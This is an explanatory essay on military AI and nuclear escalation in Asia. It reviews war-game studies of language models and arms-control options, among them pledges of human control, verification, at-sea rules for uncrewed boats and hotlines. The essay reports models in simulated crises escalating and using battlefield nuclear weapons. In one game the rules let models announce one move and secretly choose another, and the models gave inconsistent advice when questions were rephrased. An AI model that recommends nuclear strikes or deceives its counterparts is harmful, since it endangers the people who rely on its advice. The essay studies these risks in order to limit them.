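Armed forces are also starting to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to analyse information and suggest plans. One project in the American strategy is to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Researchers have studied how such models might behave in a crisis by putting them in simulated ones.

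An early and influential study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024 tested five language models. In each simulation, one model ran all eight imaginary countries, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every model tended to escalate and build up arms, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases the escalation ended in nuclear war. The 2025 paper also found that two simple, non-technical changes to the set-up substantially reduced escalation.

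In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared how language models and 214 national security experts played the same game, which involved a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had no nuclear options. The models broadly agreed with the human teams, but could be more aggressive and were sensitive to changes in the scenario.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself.

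| Model | Used battlefield nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 12 of 14 | Never |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 11 of 14 | Once, by choice |
| **GPT-5.2** | 9 of 14 | Twice, both times by accident |

The simulation occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, and only that player knew it was an accident. This rule turned GPT-5.2's actions into all-out war in two games, but GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

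No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Threats seldom worked, since opponents backed down after only a quarter of the nuclear-level moves. The result most relevant to a competition in speed is that GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in open-ended games, but in all eight in games with a time limit. Payne cautions that the deadlines were built into different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

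Two later studies suggest that small changes in a question can affect a model's advice as much as the crisis does. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a game where a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the enemy could not retaliate. Each model played 30 times in each language and situation. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. But five of the other models launched in most runs in every language. American and Japanese officers who consulted the same model in their own languages might therefore get different advice, or the model might advise both to strike.

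*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In crises that could escalate, between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of a model's answers threatened or used nuclear weapons, and most of these were threats. ERNIE and GLM are both Chinese, so there is no simple national pattern. When the researchers asked each question five times and changed only the order of the options, a model gave the same answer every time on just 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

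None of these games can show how likely a real nuclear war is. The models faced no real consequences, and Touchent told the model that its leaders expected to win. The models in Payne's games played heads of state, whereas armed forces mostly want models to help analysts and planners, who can ignore bad advice. Companies have also since released newer models, which may behave differently. The models' inconsistency is more worrying than their aggression because it matters even when a person makes the final decision. An officer who asks a model only once, in a hurry, cannot tell whether it would have answered differently a minute later.

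### Automation and nuclear decisions

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A 2022 North Korean law requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, although it does not specify that a machine would give the order. A weak state that fears losing its leaders at the start of a war has the strongest reason to automate retaliation. Payne cites experimental research suggesting that automation may also make nuclear threats more credible because it leaves people less control.

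The seven states' promises cover the decision to fire but not the analysis that comes before it, which some people think AI could make safer. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and detecting it, checking the data and briefing the leader take 20. The leader then has ten minutes to decide. AI that halved the time needed for the analysis would give the leader 20. The extra time helps only if the armed forces do not use it to launch sooner and the leader can use it to question the warning, which requires finding out why the software raised the alarm.

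AI could save India and Pakistan much less time, because a missile could cross between them in well under 15 minutes. In May 2026, Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria, who commands Pakistan's rocket force, warned the Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence summit in Singapore, that AI could speed up war until "a human can't evaluate the situation fast enough". People would then act irrationally and go to extremes, he said. The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat* also quotes General Onno Eichelsheim, the Dutch chief of defence, who called AI "a huge risk in escalation" but added that armed forces were already using it and would continue to.

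These officers know how their own forces make decisions, so their warnings deserve some weight, but they gave no measurements. Pakistan would also benefit if India, which has far more money, automated more slowly. The Next Web counts China among the countries whose officers gave this warning, but the remarks it quotes from Major General Meng Xiangqing concern China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first and are not evidence that the PLA worries about speed.

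### When nobody is on board

The best evidence that uncrewed systems could make crises milder comes from war games that political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran for *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Groups of players faced the same crisis, except that some lost a crewed aircraft to enemy fire and others lost a drone. Those who lost a drone retaliated less because they had no dead crew to avenge and could more easily let the matter drop.

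However, governments may be more willing to send a drone on a dangerous mission, and their rivals more willing to shoot it down. If drones made incidents five times as common but each one a third as likely to escalate, the total risk of escalation would rise by two-thirds.

Real incidents in the region mostly fit Lin-Greenberg's finding. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days while the two governments argued over an apology. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines, near its mother ship. Washington protested, and China returned the drone within a week. The cases differ in other ways, since the drone was unarmed and collected ocean data. In 2022 the two Koreas flew drones across their shared border, and no one died.

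Governments do not always treat drones as expendable, at least in public. In 2013, after a Chinese drone flew near the Senkaku Islands, Japan considered shooting down any that entered its airspace and ignored warnings. China's defence ministry said shooting one down would be an act of war. Japan has not shot down a Chinese drone. Using drones also did not keep the peace between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when both countries used missiles and other weapons as well.

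Lin-Greenberg's games and these incidents involve the loss of machines, and they offer much less evidence about what happens when a machine kills someone. In the South China Sea, an armed drone boat could react wrongly to a sudden turn and hit a fishing crew instead of another drone. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines said in 2024 that a wilful act that killed a Filipino there would come very close to an act of war. If the boat had fired on its own after losing contact with its operators, Manila and Beijing might disagree about whether anyone had acted wilfully.

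## Agreements and other ways to limit the competition

The Philippines and China could agree beforehand that an armed uncrewed boat that loses contact with its operators must turn back without firing. Both navies would keep their boats, and neither would need to inspect the other's software. Rules like this and hotlines apply late in the cycle of action and reaction between two rivals, when their forces meet. Earlier in the cycle, governments can reassure each other about their intentions or limit the weapons they own. So far they have mostly offered reassurance, which requires them to give up little.

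### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024, in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, calls this an important political foundation for controlling other risks. But the statement is not a treaty, and neither leader offered a way to verify it. A rival can also infer little from it about the other side's wider aims, because a leader planning to invade Taiwan would want personal control of nuclear weapons as much as any other leader.

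The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the meaning of "appropriate" can vary by weapon. Because the directive is policy, not law, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could in principle waive it.

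In 2023 Washington also launched a non-binding Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 states have joined. A separate series of summits, REAIM, has lost support from the great powers. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action at the first summit in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the more detailed document that followed in Seoul in 2024. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

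| | UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2023 | US Political Declaration | New binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | For, but against a similar one in 2025 | Wrote it | Opposes them |
| **China** | Abstained | Has not joined | Supports a ban on a very narrow class of weapons |
| **India** | Against | Has not joined | Considers a treaty premature |
| **Japan** | For | Joined | Wants rules that the main military powers accept, and says it will not build fully autonomous lethal weapons |

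China's position on banning autonomous weapons is less strict than it sounds. In a 2018 paper, China defined the weapons it wanted to ban as lethal, fully autonomous, indiscriminate, able to evolve on their own and impossible to stop once started, so the ban would probably not cover a drone boat that can be switched off.

General Assembly resolutions are not binding, but they show how many governments want rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports one such vote. Binding rules would more likely come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members work by consensus. At its review conference in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to negotiate a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).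 The states agreed only to more talks, aimed at regulating the weapons by 2028. The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed this, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The text leaves open whether any rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

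Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times this year. In Beijing in May, their governments discussed autonomous weapons only in outline and signed nothing, according to The Next Web. They endorsed "strategic stability", but the Council on Foreign Relations points out that they define it differently.

In Washington in September, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House's version of the text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while Beijing's uses "AI" (ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Trump has also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

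After the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had reached a more ambitious agreement: people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

The Chinese accounts do not confirm this. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but he does not mention military use. He does not mention it in the longer Chinese version on the PLA's news website either. The presidents may have made a promise that Beijing prefers not to publish, or Bessent may have read a military meaning into a general remark. Either way,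 the agreement is less firmly established than the one from 2024, which both governments announced.

By late November, neither the US nor China had explained how their agreement on military AI would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A "major" action presumably includes an invasion but not two boats shooting at each other near a shoal, where software is most likely to fire first. A general might also satisfy the agreement by approving an air campaign and letting software choose every target. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

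### What inspectors could check

A limit on military AI itself would be very hard to verify, because the owner can change the software overnight and inspectors have nothing physical to measure. Governments would be more likely to succeed in limiting something they can see.

| What to check | How | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| **Deployed platforms** | Satellites and visits to bases | Better software on the same number of vehicles |
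| **Test procedures** | Written descriptions and demonstrations | A fielded version that differs from the tested one |
| **Human authorisation of nuclear use** | Briefings on who must approve a launch | A hidden automatic mode |
| **Exercises with uncrewed systems** | Notice weeks ahead, with observers | Many small exercises below the threshold |

Counting works for large uncrewed submarines and ships because they need piers and take months to build. Counting small attack drones would be hopeless because China's commercial drone factories could produce huge numbers of them without looking like arms plants.

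Test procedures are a more promising subject. Bessent said before Shenzhen that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models. Officers could disclose how many trials a weapon must pass, in what weather and under how much jamming, without showing any code. The results are riskier to share, since a rival that learned when a drone fails would know how to defeat it. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Moscow and Beijing, which found that the two sides needed more trust to share more complex technology.

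Other countries cannot verify a state's promise that humans will authorise any use of nuclear weapons. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation if its leaders were dead, and kept it secret for years. However, this is the promise that leaders have the most reason to keep even without verification, because few want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them.

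The Stockholm agreement of 1986 is a good precedent for giving notice of military exercises. It required European states, the United States and Canada to give 42 days' warning of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. A troop threshold would miss a drone attack that five soldiers could launch, so a new agreement would have to count uncrewed vehicles. The United States and China have had a voluntary arrangement for notifying each other of major military activities since 2014, and could add uncrewed systems to it. The 1991 agreement between India and Pakistan also leaves out drones, though it keeps combat aircraft 10 km from the other country's airspace.

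Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, has suggested more broadly that the United States and China consider a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. He thinks a global convention on military AI is unrealistic for now (Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). A moratorium would face the verification problem and also a political one, because whoever was ahead when it began would stay ahead.

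### Rules for boats with nobody on board

In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* scraped against Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Collisions like these led to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. American and Soviet captains promised not to hamper each other's formations or aim weapons at each other's ships in mock attacks. They used agreed signals and gave notice of dangerous activities, and the two navies met every year to review complaints in private. Serious incidents became less common, even though the two fleets kept growing.

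The negotiators never agreed on a minimum distance between ships. A captain can judge what counts as too close, but the software on an uncrewed boat needs a number. A version for uncrewed vessels might have five rules:

1. An armed uncrewed boat identifies itself by radio and shows a distinctive light.
2. It stays at least 1 km from the other side's vessels.
3. If it loses its link, it turns back the way it came and does not fire.
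4. The other side does not board, tow or attack a boat that is turning back.
5. Duty officers on shore report any incident to each other within an hour, and the navies compare radar tracks once a year.

In the earlier hypothetical case, jamming cut both boats' links when they were 3 km apart and closing at 1.5 km a minute. Under these rules they would have 80 seconds to turn before they came within 1 km of each other. The fourth rule matters as much as the third, because it removes a navy's reason to order its boats to fight on without a link.

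Each side can use its own radar to check compliance, which is the great advantage of such an agreement. The rules cover only what a boat does, so neither side needs to know whether it has a hidden attack mode. If one side cheats, the other loses a boat or two and knows the agreement has failed.

A navy could still attack and blame a lost link. Disputed waters are the more serious problem. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, despite the 1972 agreement, because Moscow thought they had no right to be in waters it claimed. China says much the same about Philippine vessels in the South China Sea. Chinese coast guard and militia boats do much of the blocking and ramming there, but the region's code for unplanned encounters, which navies adopted in 2014, is voluntary and does not cover them.

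### Hotlines

The record of crisis communication in Asia is mixed. In May 2025 senior Indian and Pakistani officers arranged the ceasefire over their military hotline. But when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing had suspended talks on maritime safety in 2022 to protest against Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and it may also withhold contact in a more serious crisis.

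Qi would make an AI channel easier to answer by limiting its purpose. Its staff would establish only whether an anomaly was "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", and would not try to solve the crisis or settle who was to blame. They would use a short form covering the time, the systems affected, any signs of deception and the steps taken to contain the anomaly. A Chinese officer might report that a drone swarm had left its exercise area at 14:10 because of a navigation fault and that its operators were bringing it back. The other side could compare the message with its own radar data in case it was a lie.

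The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September still falls far short of this. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Neither government has said whether a malfunctioning weapon would count as an incident.

### The case against restraint

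Critics object that arms control assumes a rival who mainly wants to be safe. If China means to take Taiwan even if it doesn't feel threatened, restraint by Taipei and Washington would make an invasion easier, while a strong defence might deter it. China could also cheat more easily than the United States, where auditors, journalists and members of Congress regularly expose what the Pentagon is doing.

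The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections, supports the critics. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Without inspections, a ban on some kind of military software would be just as easy to break.

The Soviet Union cheated, but its motive is less clear. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe President Nixon's 1969 announcement that he was ending the American programme. If so, fear was part of the reason they cheated. That does not help the critics' opponents much, because the Soviet Union broke the agreement whatever its motive.

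The objection is most convincing in the Taiwan Strait, where an equal limit on drones alone would leave China with its advantage in ships and missiles.

Limits can help even two states that distrust each other. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, argued that verification is good enough if a country would discover any militarily important violation in time to respond and deny the violator any benefit. Small violations could then go unnoticed without much harm. By this standard, a government needs to rely more on its satellites than on its rival's good faith, so inspections can give it enough trust to make restraint worthwhile.

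The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 met Nitze's standard fairly well. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile-defence sites each, later one, with no more than 100 interceptors at a site. If each side wanted to be sure that 100 warheads would get through, and its rival built 1,000 interceptors that each stopped one warhead, it would need 1,100 warheads. Both would spend a great deal, and 100 warheads would still get through. A missile defence also needs enormous radars that take years to build. In 1983 American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty. Moscow eventually admitted the violation and took the radar down before the Soviet Union had a nationwide defence.

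Military AI has no equivalent of those radars. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that private companies lead its development, and that the technology may have advanced by the time negotiators finish. The missile-defence treaty also had only two parties, while a limit on drones around Taiwan would have to satisfy at least China, the United States, Taiwan and Japan.

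The balance of power is different too. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded only after each superpower could destroy the other. Most of the Chinese experts Bresnick read thought China was behind in military AI, so Beijing might see a moratorium now as another Baruch Plan.

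Even well-verified treaties last only as long as their members want them. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

Large uncrewed submarines and ships could probably pass Nitze's test, and so could rules about how boats behave at sea. Targeting software could not.

### Restraint without an agreement

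Governments can also act alone. Peter Quaranto, in an essay for the Kroc Institute, recommends voluntary national safeguards for countries not ready for a treaty. A state could buy sea mines and short-range drones instead of long-range drones, or publish rules for when its weapons may fire. But it is hard to get a rival to notice such steps and believe them.

A later Cold War promise was more successful than Nixon's. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with equipment for crossing rivers. Western governments gradually came to take this seriously, because the Soviet Union was giving up a lot, they could watch the tanks leave, and an army without bridging equipment is less able to invade. A government making a promise about software would be in a position closer to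 Nixon's, who had asked Moscow to believe that nothing was going on inside closed laboratories.

Published doctrine has a poorer record. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but American planners have never relied on that promise. Rivals do read such documents. Qi cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as evidence that American restraint "has been institutionalized". But Qi is a Chinese university scholar who favours cooperation, and there is no public evidence that the directive has changed what the PLA buys.
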